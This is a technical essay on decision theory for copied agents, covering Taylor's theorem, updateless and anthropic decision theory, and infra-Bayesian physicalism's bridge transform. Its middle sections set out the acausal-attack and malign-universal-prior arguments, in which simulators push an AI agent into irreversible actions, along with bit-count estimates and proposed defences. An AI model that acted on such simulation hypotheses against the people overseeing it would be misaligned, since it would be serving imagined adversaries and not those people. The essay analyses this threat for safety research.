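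A memoryless Cartesian environment passes through a sequence of states. In each state the agent receives an observation and acts, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The process ends in a final state that has a utility. The agent sees only its current observation, so a policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action after each observation. The model represents copies as successive states, in each of which the agent can't remember the others. In Newcomb's problem, for example, one state contains the predictor's simulation and a later one contains the real agent.

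Let $F_\pi(s)$ be the expected number of times the process visits state $s$ under policy $\pi$. Let $Q_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected final utility if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ this once and follows $\pi$ from then on. An agent that sees observation $o$ and uses self-indication gives each state that looks like $o$ a weight of $F_\pi(s)$. A causal decision theorist with these weights values action $a$ at

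$$\sum_{s \text{ looks like } o} F_\pi(s)\,Q_\pi(s,a).$$

According to the theorem, if $\pi$ is the best policy overall, every action it ever takes after $o$ has the highest value by this measure.

To prove this, suppose that $\pi$ sometimes takes action $b$ after $o$, although another action $a$ has a higher value. Now suppose a new policy differs from $\pi$ only in that, after $o$, it is more likely to take $a$ by $\varepsilon$ and less likely to take $b$ by the same amount. On each visit to a state $s$ that looks like $o$, this change adds about $\varepsilon\,[Q_\pi(s,a) - Q_\pi(s,b)]$ to the expected utility. There are $F_\pi(s)$ such visits on average, so the total effect is $\varepsilon$ times the difference between the two actions' values, plus terms of order $\varepsilon^2$. This is positive for small enough $\varepsilon$, so the new policy is better than $\pi$, which contradicts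 the assumption that $\pi$ was the best.

For the driver, $F$ is 1 at the first exit and $p$ at the second. Continuing is worth $(4 - 3p) + p$ and leaving is worth $4p$. The difference is $4 - 6p$, which is the slope of $V(p)$ and is zero at $p = 2/3$.

The converse of the theorem is false, because the proof considers only small changes. Suppose each of Yudkowsky's green-room copies accepts with probability $p$, independently of the others. All 18 must accept on heads and both must accept on tails, so the policy is worth

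$$6p^{18} - 26p^2.$$

This is −$20 at $p = 1$ and $0 at $p = 0$. The slope at $p = 1$ is $108 - 52 = 56$, so accepting slightly less often would lose even more. The slope is ten times the $5.60 that a copy thinks it gains, because 10 copies on average see green. A causal thirder who expects the other copies to accept will therefore accept too, and the copies' total stays at −$20. Two-boxing persisted for the same reason when Neal's predictor ran three simulations. By Taylor's theorem, the best policy is stable, but an agent may keep following a stable policy that is far from the best.

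A commenter on Taylor's post shows that the best policy is stable for evidential halfers too, if an agent's choice is evidence only about instances with the same observation. Conitzer's example of the white and black rooms shows why that condition is necessary.

### Choosing the policy first

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed, avoids bad stable policies by having the agent compare whole policies using the probabilities it had at the start. The agent picks the best policy and takes the action it assigns to the agent's present history. It refuses Yudkowsky's deal and continues with probability 2/3 on the motorway. In Three Awakenings it presses Right with a probability of about 15% each day, which earns about $221 on average, or always presses Left for $200 if it cannot randomise. If the agent can foresee a bookmaker's bets and decline them all, it cannot be led into a sure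 loss, because declining is one of the policies it compares. It also doesn't need to estimate how likely it is to be one copy rather than another.

Critics object that good betting behaviour is a poor reason to choose a belief. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* accepts that an evidential decision theorist who uses self-indication will sometimes act against her earlier plans, but argues that this does not show that self-indication is wrong as a rule of belief. A commenter on that essay answers that an agent who foresaw this would prefer to modify itself first, so most later agents would be updateless anyway. This answer applies only to agents that had a chance to prepare. It does not apply if a machine tosses a coin and creates either one Beauty or two, because no earlier Beauty could have made a plan.

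Armstrong applies the principle that how a problem came about is irrelevant to the decision, so the Beauties should act as if an earlier self had planned for them. His anthropic decision theory also extends policy choice to agents that are not identical. He defines a *linking* as a restriction on the agents' possible joint decisions, such as "we will both choose the same". A linking is *self-confirming* if it comes true whenever all the agents believe it. For two identical agents, "we will both choose the same" is self-confirming, but "we will choose differently" is not, because it turns out false even if both believe it. An agent that follows Armstrong's theory adopts any self-confirming linking that the other agents would also adopt. It then maximises expected utility given that linking, using the probabilities an outsider would assign to the possible worlds. Agents that differ may disagree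 about which linking to adopt, and Armstrong does not settle how they should divide the gains.

These agents need to know how much the copies matter to them, but not how likely they are to be a given copy. Armstrong illustrates this with a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Beauty can buy one for £$x$ each time she wakes.

| What Beauty wants to maximise | Value of always buying | Highest acceptable price |
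|---|---|---|
| Money for a cause, or the total welfare of her copies | $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2(1-x) - \tfrac{1}{2}x$ | £2/3 |
| The average welfare of her copies | $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-x) - \tfrac{1}{2}x$ | £1/2 |

The first Beauty bets like a thirder and the second like a halfer, though neither has used a rule for self-locating belief. A selfish Beauty might do either. Suppose the machine creates one of two possible bodies on heads and both on tails. If Beauty cares only about her own body, then half the time on heads she doesn't exist and has nothing to lose. Buying is worth $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-x) - \tfrac{1}{4}x$, so she will pay up to £2/3. If on heads she cares about whichever copy exists, because it would be psychologically the same as her, she will pay only up to £1/2.

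Armstrong concludes that Dutch books cannot decide between self-sampling and self-indication, because each depends on an assumption about how the copies value each other. The bookmaker's guaranteed profit in Hitchcock's case is a loss for Beauty only if she adds up what she wins and loses on different days. I find this persuasive as a point about betting, but the theorist must still make the choice that determined what Orseau's agents did, now about the agent's values instead of its beliefs.

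### Instances with false memories

Choosing policies creates a further difficulty because a policy also covers histories that never took place, and someone could run the agent's program on one of them. Suppose a technician creates 100 instances that falsely remember waking in a green room and hearing Yudkowsky's offer, and fines each of them $1 for refusing. If the agent knows about the technician and cares equally about all its instances, its best policy is now to accept. Refusing would cost the deceived instances $100 in total, while accepting loses an average of $20 in the real experiment. A copy in a real green room therefore accepts a bad deal to spare the deceived instances their fines.

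Perhaps it should, if the fines are real and it cares about whoever pays them. But then its behaviour in real situations depends on which false memories other people decide to create. The technician may also give an instance false memories of its own actions. Suppose the agent considers a policy of always refusing such deals, and the world contains an instance that remembers having accepted one. In a Cartesian environment this history has probability 0 under that policy, so the action the policy assigns to it makes no difference. In a physical world the instance exists and will do something, and it isn't clear whether the agent follows the policy in a world that contains it. Infra-Bayesian physicalism has a "fair" counterfactual for this problem.

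A Cartesian theory can thus be repaired to handle every bet in this section, provided that it evaluates whole policies and is given a list of the agent's instances and how much each one matters. Taylor's model includes no method for finding those instances. She notes that fitting Newcomb's problem into the model requires first identifying the predictor's simulation as a copy of the agent. She adds that she does not know how to extend the theorem to environments that are not Cartesian, such as one in which the agent simulates the predictor.

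## Can an adversary influence an agent by simulating it?

Kosoy and Appel describe an adversary who never acts in the agent's world and may not even exist. The adversary has influence only because the agent believes it may be living in the adversary's simulation. Kosoy and Appel call this an acausal attack, because the adversary causes nothing that happens to the agent. By contrast, a technician who wants to influence an agent through false memories has to build deceived instances in the agent's own world.

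### Kappa and Mu

Kappa is a very intelligent Cartesian agent in our world. Mu is a very intelligent reasoner in some merely possible universe and wants to affect ours. Mu simulates Kappa's surroundings so accurately that they produce exactly the observations Kappa has had so far. The attack then works like this:

1. Kappa's hypotheses have to predict its observations. The true hypothesis therefore consists of the laws of our physics and a bridge rule that picks out Kappa's camera and motors.
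2. A rival hypothesis consists of the laws of Mu's universe and a bridge rule that finds Kappa's observations there. Mu can store them wherever a very short rule would find them.
3. If the shorter bridge rule makes the rival hypothesis shorter overall, Kappa's simplicity prior favours it, and Kappa becomes confident that it is in the simulation.
4. Mu keeps the simulation accurate until Kappa faces an important decision that it cannot reverse. From then on, the simulation rewards Kappa for having done what Mu wants.
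5. Kappa foresees this and does what Mu wants. In our world nobody rewards it, but the action is irreversible.

Kappa can do this only if it can work out what Mu wants. Kosoy and Appel think it could, if it became good enough at "metacosmology", the study of which universes produce intelligent agents and what those agents value.

Having no hypothesis that contains AIXI doesn't protect AIXI from an adversary's simulations. A Cartesian environment only has to return percepts when given actions, and a simulation of Kappa's surroundings does that without running Kappa.

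### Counting the bits

Let $p$ be the length in bits of the laws of our physics, and $B$ the length of the bridge rule to Kappa. Let $m$ be the length of the laws of Mu's universe, $b$ the length of the rule for reading Mu's output, and $s$ the number of bits needed to pick out Kappa's observations if Mu simulates other agents too. The hostile hypothesis is then shorter than the true one by

$$k = (p + B) - (m + b + s)$$

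bits. Each bit halves a hypothesis's weight, so before any data arrive the odds are $2^k$ to 1 in favour of the hostile hypothesis. After data $D$ they are

$$2^k \cdot \frac{P(D \mid \text{hostile})}{P(D \mid \text{true})}.$$

As long as Mu's simulation is accurate, the fraction equals 1, so the odds remain $2^k$ to 1 however long Kappa has been watching.

Suppose both sets of laws take 1,000 bits, the bridge rule to Kappa takes 500, Mu's rule takes 100, and picking out Kappa takes 20. Then $k$ is 380, and the odds are about $10^{114}$ to 1. A much smaller $k$ would be enough. If an ordinary action gives Kappa a reward of 0.9 in either world, and Mu's preferred action gives 1 in the simulation and 0 in reality, Kappa obeys Mu once it is more than 90% confident of being simulated. That requires odds above 9 to 1, or a $k$ above about 3.2.

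Running more simulations doesn't help Mu much. If it runs $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) identical simulations, a rule that points to a particular one needs about 40 extra bits, so all these rules together weigh only as much as one rule without the extra bits. Under the self-indication assumption, by contrast, a trillion copies would count a trillion times.

In her AXRP interview on physicalism, Kosoy calls the translation from quantum fields to camera images "something monstrous", so she expects $B$ to be large. She also gives an example of how easily a Cartesian agent can expect a sudden break in the laws of nature. If somebody throws a towel over an AI's camera and every pixel goes black, the AI may consider the hypothesis that physics is normal until all the pixels are black, after which a constant of nature changes. This hypothesis is barely longer than ordinary physics, because "all pixels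 black" is a very short description in terms of observations. In terms of particles, a covered camera is a complicated event, and a law that depended on it would be absurd.

Mu's hypothesis doesn't need even those few extra bits, because the laws of Mu's universe already determine when Mu decides to change the simulation.

### The malign prior

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), by the blogger nostalgebraist, traces the idea to a 2016 blog post by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano was writing about the Solomonoff prior, which gives a string of data the combined weight of all the programs that print it. AIXI uses a version of this prior in which the programs also receive actions. Christiano argued that the prior is "malign" because some short programs simulate universes whose inhabitants would try to manipulate anyone who relied on the prior.

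He later told the story from the inhabitants' side, in an exchange with Michael Cohen under Cohen's *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. A civilisation discovers that its physics can be written as a very simple Turing machine, with perhaps 22 states. It simulates other civilisations to learn who might use a Solomonoff prior and for which decisions. It then spends a tiny part of its resources writing out the data those users will have seen, followed by a false continuation. It writes this record wherever a short program might look for output, such as in the most energetic events in its universe or in patterns of star-sized clumps of matter, and never finds out whether this works.

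Christiano adds that nobody has to run these programs, since a predictor only has to reason about what the prior contains. But then the programs' inhabitants have a motive to influence the predictor only if their choice is linked to its conclusions about them. He says the argument fails if no civilisation reasons in this way.

### Can the simulators find their victim?

Cohen's main objection is that the inhabitants cannot know how to produce output. They live on the machine's work tapes and never see its output tape. For every machine that writes a 1 under given conditions, an equally likely machine writes a 0. However clever they are, they have no reason to think that their beacon affects the output.

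Christiano replies that the inhabitants can guess. A wrong guess produces garbage, which the data soon rule out. Swapping 0 and 1 halves the weight of the hostile programs, but it also halves the weight of the harmless programs that read a camera on Earth, so the odds stay the same. Unlike the people who built that camera, the inhabitants are trying to make their output easy for a short program to find, and they can use many channels at once. I think this answers the objection as far as the odds are concerned, because the attack's chance can be small as long as it is larger than the camera's.

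The inhabitants must also care enough to try. If they do so with a probability of only 1%, Christiano says, this costs about 7 bits. Cohen doubts that rational agents would choose important actions at random, and thinks that the bits for many such unlikely choices add up. He eventually put numbers on them:

| What the program must produce | Estimate in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A universe with goal-directed agents | 18 | 10–50 |
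| Output that has not begun before they can control it | 18 | 10–30 |
| Correct guesses about how to control the output | 40 | 18–150 |
| A decision to output data that matter to someone | 15 | 8–35 |
| A decision to deceive at the critical moment | 5 | 1–12 |
| *Harmless alternative:* a program that selects important data directly | 30 | 18–100 |

The hostile steps add up to 96 bits. The harmless alternative is a program that searches possible worlds for data that important decisions depend on and prints it accurately. It avoids the long bridge rule much as the attackers do, and takes only 30 bits. On these estimates the attack is 66 bits behind, which means odds of about $7 \times 10^{19}$ to 1 against it. After further discussion, Cohen reduced the 40-bit estimate to 25, which leaves the attack 51 bits behind.

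Christiano thinks a program that looks for patterns simulators could make on purpose would be shorter than one that looks for important decisions. He also points out that assigning 20 bits to the last two hostile steps implies that only one civilisation in a million tries, which he finds surprisingly low but not indefensible. Nobody has written any of these programs, and the low ends of the hostile ranges add up to only 47 bits, so the exchange does not settle whether $k$ is positive.

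### Does Mu's universe cost more than it saves?

Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, compares the laws of the attackers' universe, "Adversaria", with the information needed to locate one predictor in ours. He had first thought the argument failed because the attackers' simulation must also specify that predictor's planet. He now thinks Adversaria has an advantage, because its inhabitants care only about decision makers and so need to choose only among planets with life. The Solomonoff prior doesn't favor such planets, and also assigns probability to its data coming from a dust cloud or the inside of a star, although we know that anything making predictions about our universe runs on a physical system in it.

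Wyeth doesn't know whether this advantage exceeds the length of Adversaria's laws, but he expects the difference to be modest. If intelligent life spreads through the whole of Adversaria, a short description of that universe also gives a short description of intelligence, which reduces the number of bits needed to locate a predictor in ours. He concludes that the argument isn't obviously flawed, but guesses that the Solomonoff prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

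Program lengths also depend on the universal machine that runs the programs. For pure prediction, changing the machine alters the number of errors by at most a constant. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, no such bound is known for AIXI, and an adversarial choice of machine can make it misbehave drastically. Even for a predictor, a constant of 50 bits changes the starting odds by a factor of about $10^{15}$. Attackers can focus on victims whose machine happens to need only a short program for the attackers' universe.

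### Would limits on computing time help?

The Solomonoff prior ignores how long a program runs, so a program can simulate billions of years of history before it prints anything. To exclude such programs, a commenter on Wyeth's essay proposes considering only programs below a fixed length and running time, and claims that the resulting predictor does nearly as well as any program within those limits. Another commenter answers that the limit would also exclude a full simulation of our own universe. The remaining hypotheses would be efficient shortcuts, and some of them might be predictors with aims of their own.

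In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, Nostalgebraist also raises a doubt about computing power. The attackers have to understand the prior well enough to control its output, using less computation than their victim needs to use the prior. He asks why this gap should exist. A commenter replies that such gaps are common, since almost every problem has algorithms of very different efficiency, but agrees that the attackers' algorithm must be more efficient than the victim's.

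Kosoy believes that the attack would still work under any realistic limit. A real agent can't simulate the universe, so it has to reason about it abstractly, and it can reason about Mu in the same way. This makes the attack independent of Solomonoff's prior but more dependent on metacosmology. An agent that can't work out what Mu would reward has no reason to do one thing rather than another. The influence of several attackers with opposed aims might also cancel out, unless they can coordinate.

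### Do wrong predictions discard the simulators?

Once the simulation departs from reality, the agent's observations count against the simulation hypothesis. A hypothesis that starts 10 bits ahead loses its lead after ten observations to which it gave half the probability that the true hypothesis did. A single observation eliminates a hypothesis that gave it zero probability. The total loss that bad hypotheses can cause a Solomonoff predictor is at most about the length of the true hypothesis.

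That limit still allows a serious error. In the illustration above, the true hypothesis is 1,500 bits long. If Mu's hypothesis assigns probability 1 to a false outcome, Kappa gives the true outcome a probability of about $2^{-380}$, a loss of 380 bits. The theorem allows this loss, and it may come at the one decision that cannot be undone. A commenter on Wyeth's essay says that such hypotheses can predict well on average and still contain deliberate, carefully timed errors.

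There may also be many hostile hypotheses, each departing from reality at a different important moment. Wyeth argues that these moments become rarer because they must have short descriptions, and the number of short descriptions is limited. For example, at most 2,047 moments can have descriptions of ten bits or fewer. A predictor should therefore eventually learn that it isn't in this kind of simulation, though Wyeth admits that this could take many years.

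An agent may not learn from its own actions whether Mu's incentives are real. Kappa can comply with a promise and notice that no reward comes, but if Mu threatens to punish disobedience, a Kappa that always obeys never tests the threat. Similarly, an AIXI that always takes both boxes never finds out what it would get by taking only one.

Another commenter suggests that Kappa could refuse to do what simulators want, so they would have no reason to simulate it. This resembles choosing a policy in advance. The reply is that Kappa needs a model of its situation before it can choose any policy, and to Kappa a hostile hypothesis looks like any other belief about the world. Refusing is easier for an agent that values things outside the simulation, since only its real instance can do much about them. But AIXI values its own stream of rewards, which Mu's simulation can supply.

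### Removing the bridge rule

A physicalist agent looks for its own program in the world, so its hypotheses need no bridge rule. Mu's universe remains a possible world in which Kappa's program runs, but Mu no longer gains anything by storing the observations in a convenient place. Kosoy and Appel conclude only that the hostile hypotheses are not overwhelmingly likely compared with the true one.

They think this should allow "consensus" to defend the agent. For example, the agent might take an irreversible action only if the action is acceptable under every hypothesis above some minimum weight. If the hostile hypothesis leads by 10 bits, the true one has about a thousandth of their combined weight, so a minimum of one in ten thousand would include it. With a lead of 380 bits, the minimum would have to be below $10^{-114}$. That would also include countless absurd hypotheses, at least one of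 which would rule out any given action, so the agent would never act.

In a discussion of the malign prior, a commenter objected that such a defence works only if the true hypothesis is within about 30 bits of the hostile one, and that removing bridge rules doesn't guarantee this. Kosoy answered that without bridge rules only the laws of physics are left to explain, and asked what a hostile hypothesis could explain about those laws that the true one doesn't. She thinks an agent would be right to take a theory of simulators seriously if it predicted an unexplained constant of nature.

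Her answer assumes that Mu's laws aren't much shorter than ours. Without bridge rules, $k$ is roughly $p - m$, so if Mu's laws were 40 bits shorter, the odds would still be a trillion to one. The physicalist claim rests on an informal argument, and no theorem limits $k$ for a physicalist agent.

Whether a Cartesian agent finds the attack convincing depends on who the agent is. Mu has a reason to simulate a powerful AI but none to simulate the person who cleans the AI's server room, so the AI and the cleaner could know the same physics and still disagree about whether they are in a simulation. Kosoy suspects that physicalists in the same universe would converge on the same beliefs. She hopes for a theorem showing this, but says she has neither a proof nor an exact statement of it.

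## How does infra-Bayesian physicalism determine which copies exist?

A theory without bridge rules needs another way to find the agent in the physics. In infra-Bayesian physicalism (Kosoy and Appel, 2021), a world runs a program when the world would look different if the program's output were different. A robot, its copy and a predictor's simulation of it all count as instances of the robot's program by this same test.

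But a program's output is a mathematical fact, and it isn't obvious what it would mean for such a fact to be different. Kosoy and Appel solve this by treating mathematics as something the agent can be uncertain about, just as it is uncertain about physics.

### Programs and physical states

A *computational universe* is a complete list of what programs output. For example, if one program multiplies 7 by 9 and another checks whether 13,872,901,381 is prime, one computational universe has the outputs "63" and "prime", another has "63" and "not prime", and a third has "16" and "prime". Only one list is correct, but an agent with limited computing time can't always tell which one. The set of all lists is $\Gamma$ (unrelated to the discount weights in AIXI's value function). If $R$ is a finite set of programs and $\Sigma$ is the set of possible outputs, then $\Gamma = \Sigma^R$, so two programs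 with one-bit outputs give four lists. The lists even assign outputs to programs that never halt, which is harmless because no observation could contradict those outputs.

The other ingredient is a set $\Phi$ of physical states, each of which describes the whole history of a world. Each hypothesis has its own $\Phi$, so one might describe the world in terms of particles and another in terms of quantum fields.

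A hypothesis $\Theta$ is a joint belief about $\Gamma$ and $\Phi$, held over pairs $(y, x)$ of a list and a physical state. It has to be joint because the links between lists and states show which programs are running. If somebody types a program into a working computer, the number on the screen will be the program's output, so the hypothesis excludes every pair in which the number and the output differ. Kosoy told Filan, the host of AXRP, that the theory would not work without such links.

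As elsewhere in infra-Bayesianism, a belief is a set, and the agent judges a policy by the member under which it does worst. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, the members are *contributions*, which are like probability distributions except that their weights may add up to less than 1. The set must contain every mixture of its members and every contribution obtained by lowering a member's weights.

### The bridge transform

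The bridge transform adds a third item to each pair, the set $\alpha$ of computational universes that the physical state does not distinguish from one another.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* explains $\alpha$ with the example of 7 times 9. If every list in $\alpha$ gives the product as 63, the computation is realised. If one list gives 16 and another gives 42, nothing in the world can depend on the answer, so nobody can have entered the problem into a working calculator, solved it in their head, or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid. Realising a computation therefore includes much more than running a program on a computer.

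In one intermediate case, two programs each output one bit, and $\alpha$ contains only the two lists on which their outputs are equal. The world then depends on whether the outputs agree but not on what they are, which a list of running programs could not express.

The formal definition starts from a contribution $\theta$ on triples $(y, \alpha, x)$. It belongs to the bridge transform of $\Theta$ if it meets two conditions:

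1. In every triple with positive weight, $y$ is a member of $\alpha$.
2. Take any function $s$ that turns computational universes into computational universes. Replace $y$ by $s(y)$ in every triple, leaving $\alpha$ and $x$ alone. Discard all triples in which $s(y)$ is not in $\alpha$, and then forget $\alpha$. What remains must belong to $\Theta$.

In symbols, condition 2 is

$$\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\;\chi_{y\in\alpha}\;(s\times\mathrm{id})_*\,\theta \;\in\; \Theta \qquad\text{for every } s:\Gamma\to\Gamma,$$

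where $(s\times\mathrm{id})_*$ makes the replacement, $\chi_{y\in\alpha}$ discards the triples and $\mathrm{pr}$ forgets $\alpha$.

Condition 1 requires the correct list to be among those the physical state leaves open. Under condition 2, facts about programs can be changed freely as long as the physical state doesn't depend on them. If $x$ leaves both $y$ and $y'$ open, then swapping one for the other without changing $x$ should produce something the hypothesis allows. When all the weight is on a single triple $(y, \alpha, x)$, the triple passes if $\Theta$ allows the pair $(y', x)$ for every $y'$ in $\alpha$.

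Consider a program with a one-bit output on a working computer. The hypothesis allows only the pairs "output 0, screen shows 0" and "output 1, screen shows 1". If the screen shows 0, $\alpha$ cannot contain the output 1, because the hypothesis excludes the pair "output 1, screen shows 0". So $\alpha$ contains only the output 0, and the program is realised. If the computer is unplugged, the screen is blank whatever the output would be. The hypothesis then allows both outputs with a blank screen, so $\alpha$ can contain both, and the program may be unrealised.

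Kosoy and Appel justify the definition mainly by its mathematical properties, and did not arrive at it through this intuition. For instance, they prove that forgetting $\alpha$ always gives back the original hypothesis, so the transform never changes what the agent believes about programs and physics. Applying the transform again, with $\alpha$ itself treated as the physical state, adds nothing new.

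Other definitions may be possible. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applies the theory to quantum measurements, says that allowing every function $s$ "doesn't feel fully principled". Each element of $\Gamma$ is a list of separate outputs for separate programs, but an arbitrary $s$ can scramble the whole list at once. The paper's results mainly use the fact that, for any two lists, some $s$ turns one into the other, so they might still hold if the definition changed.

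### A program that may run half the time

The physical world may depend on a program's output only probabilistically. For example, a lamp might light up red or blue, with probabilities that depend on a program's one-bit output. The agent assigns no probabilities to the output itself.

| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Chances if the output is 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Chances if the output is 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
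| Part that both rows share | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Remainder for output 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Remainder for output 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

A machine could produce these chances by tossing a fair coin. On heads, it ignores the program and lights the lamp red with probability 0.4 and blue with probability 0.6. On tails, it runs the program and lights the lamp red for 0 and blue for 1. If the output is 0, the chance of red is $0.5\cdot 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.7$, and if the output is 1, it is $0.5\cdot 0.4 = 0.2$. This machine leaves the program unrealised half the time. No machine with the same chances could leave it unrealised more often, because a machine's behaviour when it ignores the program has to come from the part that both rows share.

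Kosoy and Appel prove that, in general, the highest probability that the program is unrealised is 1 minus the *total variation distance* between the two rows of chances. This distance is the largest difference that the output makes to the probability of any event. Here it is $0.7 - 0.2 = 0.5$, so the program is unrealised with probability at most 0.5. If the rows were identical, the distance would be 0 and the program might not run. If the lamp were always red for 0 and always blue for 1, the distance would be 1 and the program would certainly run.

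To get this result from the definition, suppose the output is 0 and give weight 0.2 to "red, $\alpha$ contains both outputs", 0.3 to "blue, $\alpha$ contains both outputs", and 0.5 to "red, $\alpha$ contains only 0". If $s$ changes the output to 1, the last triple is removed because its $\alpha$ doesn't contain 1. This leaves 0.2 on red and 0.3 on blue. The hypothesis allows up to 0.2 and 0.8 when the output is 1, so the contribution meets the condition. Moving more of red's weight to the set with both outputs would exceed the limit of 0.2 when the output is 1, and blue's weight can't exceed 0.3 when the output is 0. The remaining weights add up to only 0.5, which is why the theory needs contributions as well as probability distributions.

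### Why ordinary probabilities are not enough

Suppose instead that the agent assigns probability 60% to output 0 and 40% to output 1, and nothing in the world depends on the program. If $\alpha$ always contains both outputs, we can choose an $s$ that turns both into 0. This puts all the weight on 0, where the hypothesis allows only 0.6, so condition 2 fails. The only contribution that passes and has weights adding up to 1 is the one in which $\alpha$ always contains just the actual output. The program therefore counts as running, even though it affects nothing and intuitively isn't running.

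An agent that assigns probabilities to every program's output would in this way conclude that nearly every program is always running. Its 60–40 estimate is a belief about mathematics, and under condition 2 it counts as something the physical world is tied to. Under Knightian uncertainty, the hypothesis also contains the distributions that assign 100% probability to 0 or to 1, so changing the output is still consistent with the hypothesis.

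The same uncertainty lets the agent consider what would happen if it acted differently. To suppose that its program takes the five-dollar bill, the agent keeps only the contributions that give every other action zero weight. This doesn't divide by a probability, so it avoids the $0/0$ that arises when an agent is sure it will take the ten. However, the hypothesis must not settle the agent's action in advance.

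In Kosoy and Appel's theory, an agent can still have ordinary prior probabilities over hypotheses, but it has to apply the bridge transform to each hypothesis separately and then average the results. Suppose one hypothesis says that a screen shows a program's output and another says that it shows the opposite. The program is realised under both. If the agent first averages the hypotheses with equal weights, both readings of the screen are equally likely whatever the program outputs, so the screen no longer seems to depend on the program. Transforming each hypothesis separately also suits hypotheses that describe physics in different terms.

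### Why further copies are always possible

The bridge transform can show that a program is running, but it can never rule out that the program is running somewhere. This is because a triple that passes with some $\alpha$ also passes with any smaller $\alpha$ that still contains $y$. In the unplugged computer example, suppose $\alpha$ contains only the output 0. If $s$ changes the output to 1, the triple is removed, nothing remains, and condition 2 holds trivially.

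Kosoy told Filan that she accepts this because any description of the world may leave out detail. There might be undiscovered structures below the level of quantum fields, and these might run further programs. A more ordinary example is a computer that calculates an answer and then erases it. If the physical states record only the final screen, the program may be unrealised, but if they also record what was in the memory chips, it certainly ran. If a theory implied from the screen alone that the program was absent, that conclusion would have to be withdrawn once the chips were included. With the bridge transform, a more detailed description can only narrow the possibilities.

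More detail doesn't always reveal more computations. If the exact brightness of each pixel is random once the digit on the screen is fixed, recording it shows nothing new about which programs ran.

An agent can therefore never rule out further copies of itself. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* models an agent as a memory tape that interacts with a quantum system. Because of this, the highest probability that some instance observes a given history is always 1, so the paper studies the highest probability that *no* instance observes it. This probability is close to 1 for sets of histories that are very unlikely under the Born rule, the standard rule for quantum probabilities, and close to 0 for very likely ones. The agreement is only approximate, and the world can realise the agent on several incompatible histories at once. The paper concludes that the theory resembles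 a many-worlds interpretation.

The original theory also has to restrict what an agent can want. A computation may always be running somewhere, so the worst case never improves for an agent that wants it not to run. The theory therefore adopts the monotonicity principle, which requires that an agent never count it as a loss when more computations are realised.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the restriction with a "conservative" bridge transform. Roughly, it keeps only the contributions in which $\alpha$ is as large as possible, so a program runs only if the hypothesis requires it to. The agent can then believe that it has no further copies.

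The drawback of the conservative transform is that learning more can bring back possibilities it had excluded. Suppose there is only one physical state and two computational universes, 1 and 2, about which the agent knows nothing. Under the conservative transform, $\alpha$ contains both, so the world certainly doesn't depend on which is correct. If the agent then learns that universe 1 is correct, $\alpha$ contains only 1, a possibility that the conservative transform had excluded but the original transform had included.

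An agent can thus be confident that there are no other copies of it, though this has a drawback. The confidence comes from a rule about what to assume without evidence, and observation may never be able to establish that no other copies exist.

### Finding the agent

To find itself, the agent needs its own source code. It can obtain this by *quining*, a standard technique that lets a program reproduce its own text. Let $G$ be the agent's program, which takes a history $h$ and returns an action. For each history, "$G$ run on $h$" is one of the computations in the lists. If that computation is realised, the world contains an instance of the agent that has observed $h$.

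Kosoy gave Filan the example of an agent that wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent first supposes that its program raises its left hand when it sees a red room, and then supposes that the program raises its right hand instead. If the hypothesis describes a different physical world in the two cases, it predicts that the agent will see a red room. A hypothesis may also describe a world with no instance of the agent, which AIXI's hypotheses cannot do because they are about AIXI's own percepts.

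When the agent is copied overnight, both instances wake with the same history $h$, so the calculation shows only that $G$ is realised on $h$. After they open their doors, it shows that $G$ is realised on $h$ followed by a street and on $h$ followed by a courtyard. The theory therefore determines which distinct histories the instances observe, but not how many instances share each one.

Kosoy thinks that the number of copies has no clear meaning. Two servers in separate rooms running the same AI look like two copies. The count is less clear if the servers stand side by side, if one computer calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, or if a computer is built with thicker wires. According to Kosoy, physicalism doesn't have to decide what counts as a separate copy, because within one history the agent either exists or doesn't. It therefore has no counterpart to the counts in Kosoy's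 own model of copied robots and in the self-indication assumption.

The definition also determines when a predictor's work counts as an instance of the agent. Suppose Newcomb's predictor has an error rate of 1%. The opaque box is full with probability 0.99 if the agent's program one-boxes and 0.01 if it two-boxes, so the distance between the two distributions is 0.98. Based on the box alone, the probability that the predictor has not realised the program is at most 2%. This holds whether the predictor ran the code or deduced the answer. A predictor that uses only the agent's age and occupation doesn't realise the program, because its prediction would be the same if the program's output were different. The theory doesn't need a judgement about whether a process is detailed enough to be a simulation, as Neal's argument did. But its list of instances relies on the agent's hypothesis about how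 the box depends on the program, and is wrong if that hypothesis is wrong.

### Which memories make an agent responsible

To evaluate a policy $\pi$, the agent must suppose that its program follows $\pi$. The simplest way to do this is to require the program to agree with $\pi$ on every possible history. Kosoy and Appel call this the *naive* counterfactual, and updateless decision theory in effect uses it. The naive counterfactual makes the agent responsible for every instance that anybody runs, including one that a technician created with false memories.

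The *fair* counterfactual requires agreement only on histories that are real:

$$\text{naive: } G(h) = \pi(h)\ \text{for every } h \qquad\qquad \text{fair: } G(h) = \pi(h)\ \text{for every real } h.$$

A history is real if, for every earlier part of it, the world realises the agent's program taking the action that the history records next. This means that every list in $\alpha$ must show the program taking each of those actions. Kosoy and Appel also assume that the agent has a computer for testing other programs, and they excuse the agent from histories in which that computer gives false results.

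Suppose the agent really lives through Monday. A technician then builds an instance that remembers Monday, accepting a bet on Tuesday, and being offered another on Wednesday morning. If nothing in the world depends on what the program would have done on Tuesday, $\alpha$ contains lists on which it accepts Tuesday's bet and lists on which it refuses. The Wednesday history isn't real, and the fair counterfactual does not determine what the program does there. If the technician also simulates Tuesday and the simulated agent accepts, the Wednesday history is real and the agent is responsible for Wednesday. If the program would have refused on Tuesday, the Wednesday history cannot be real.

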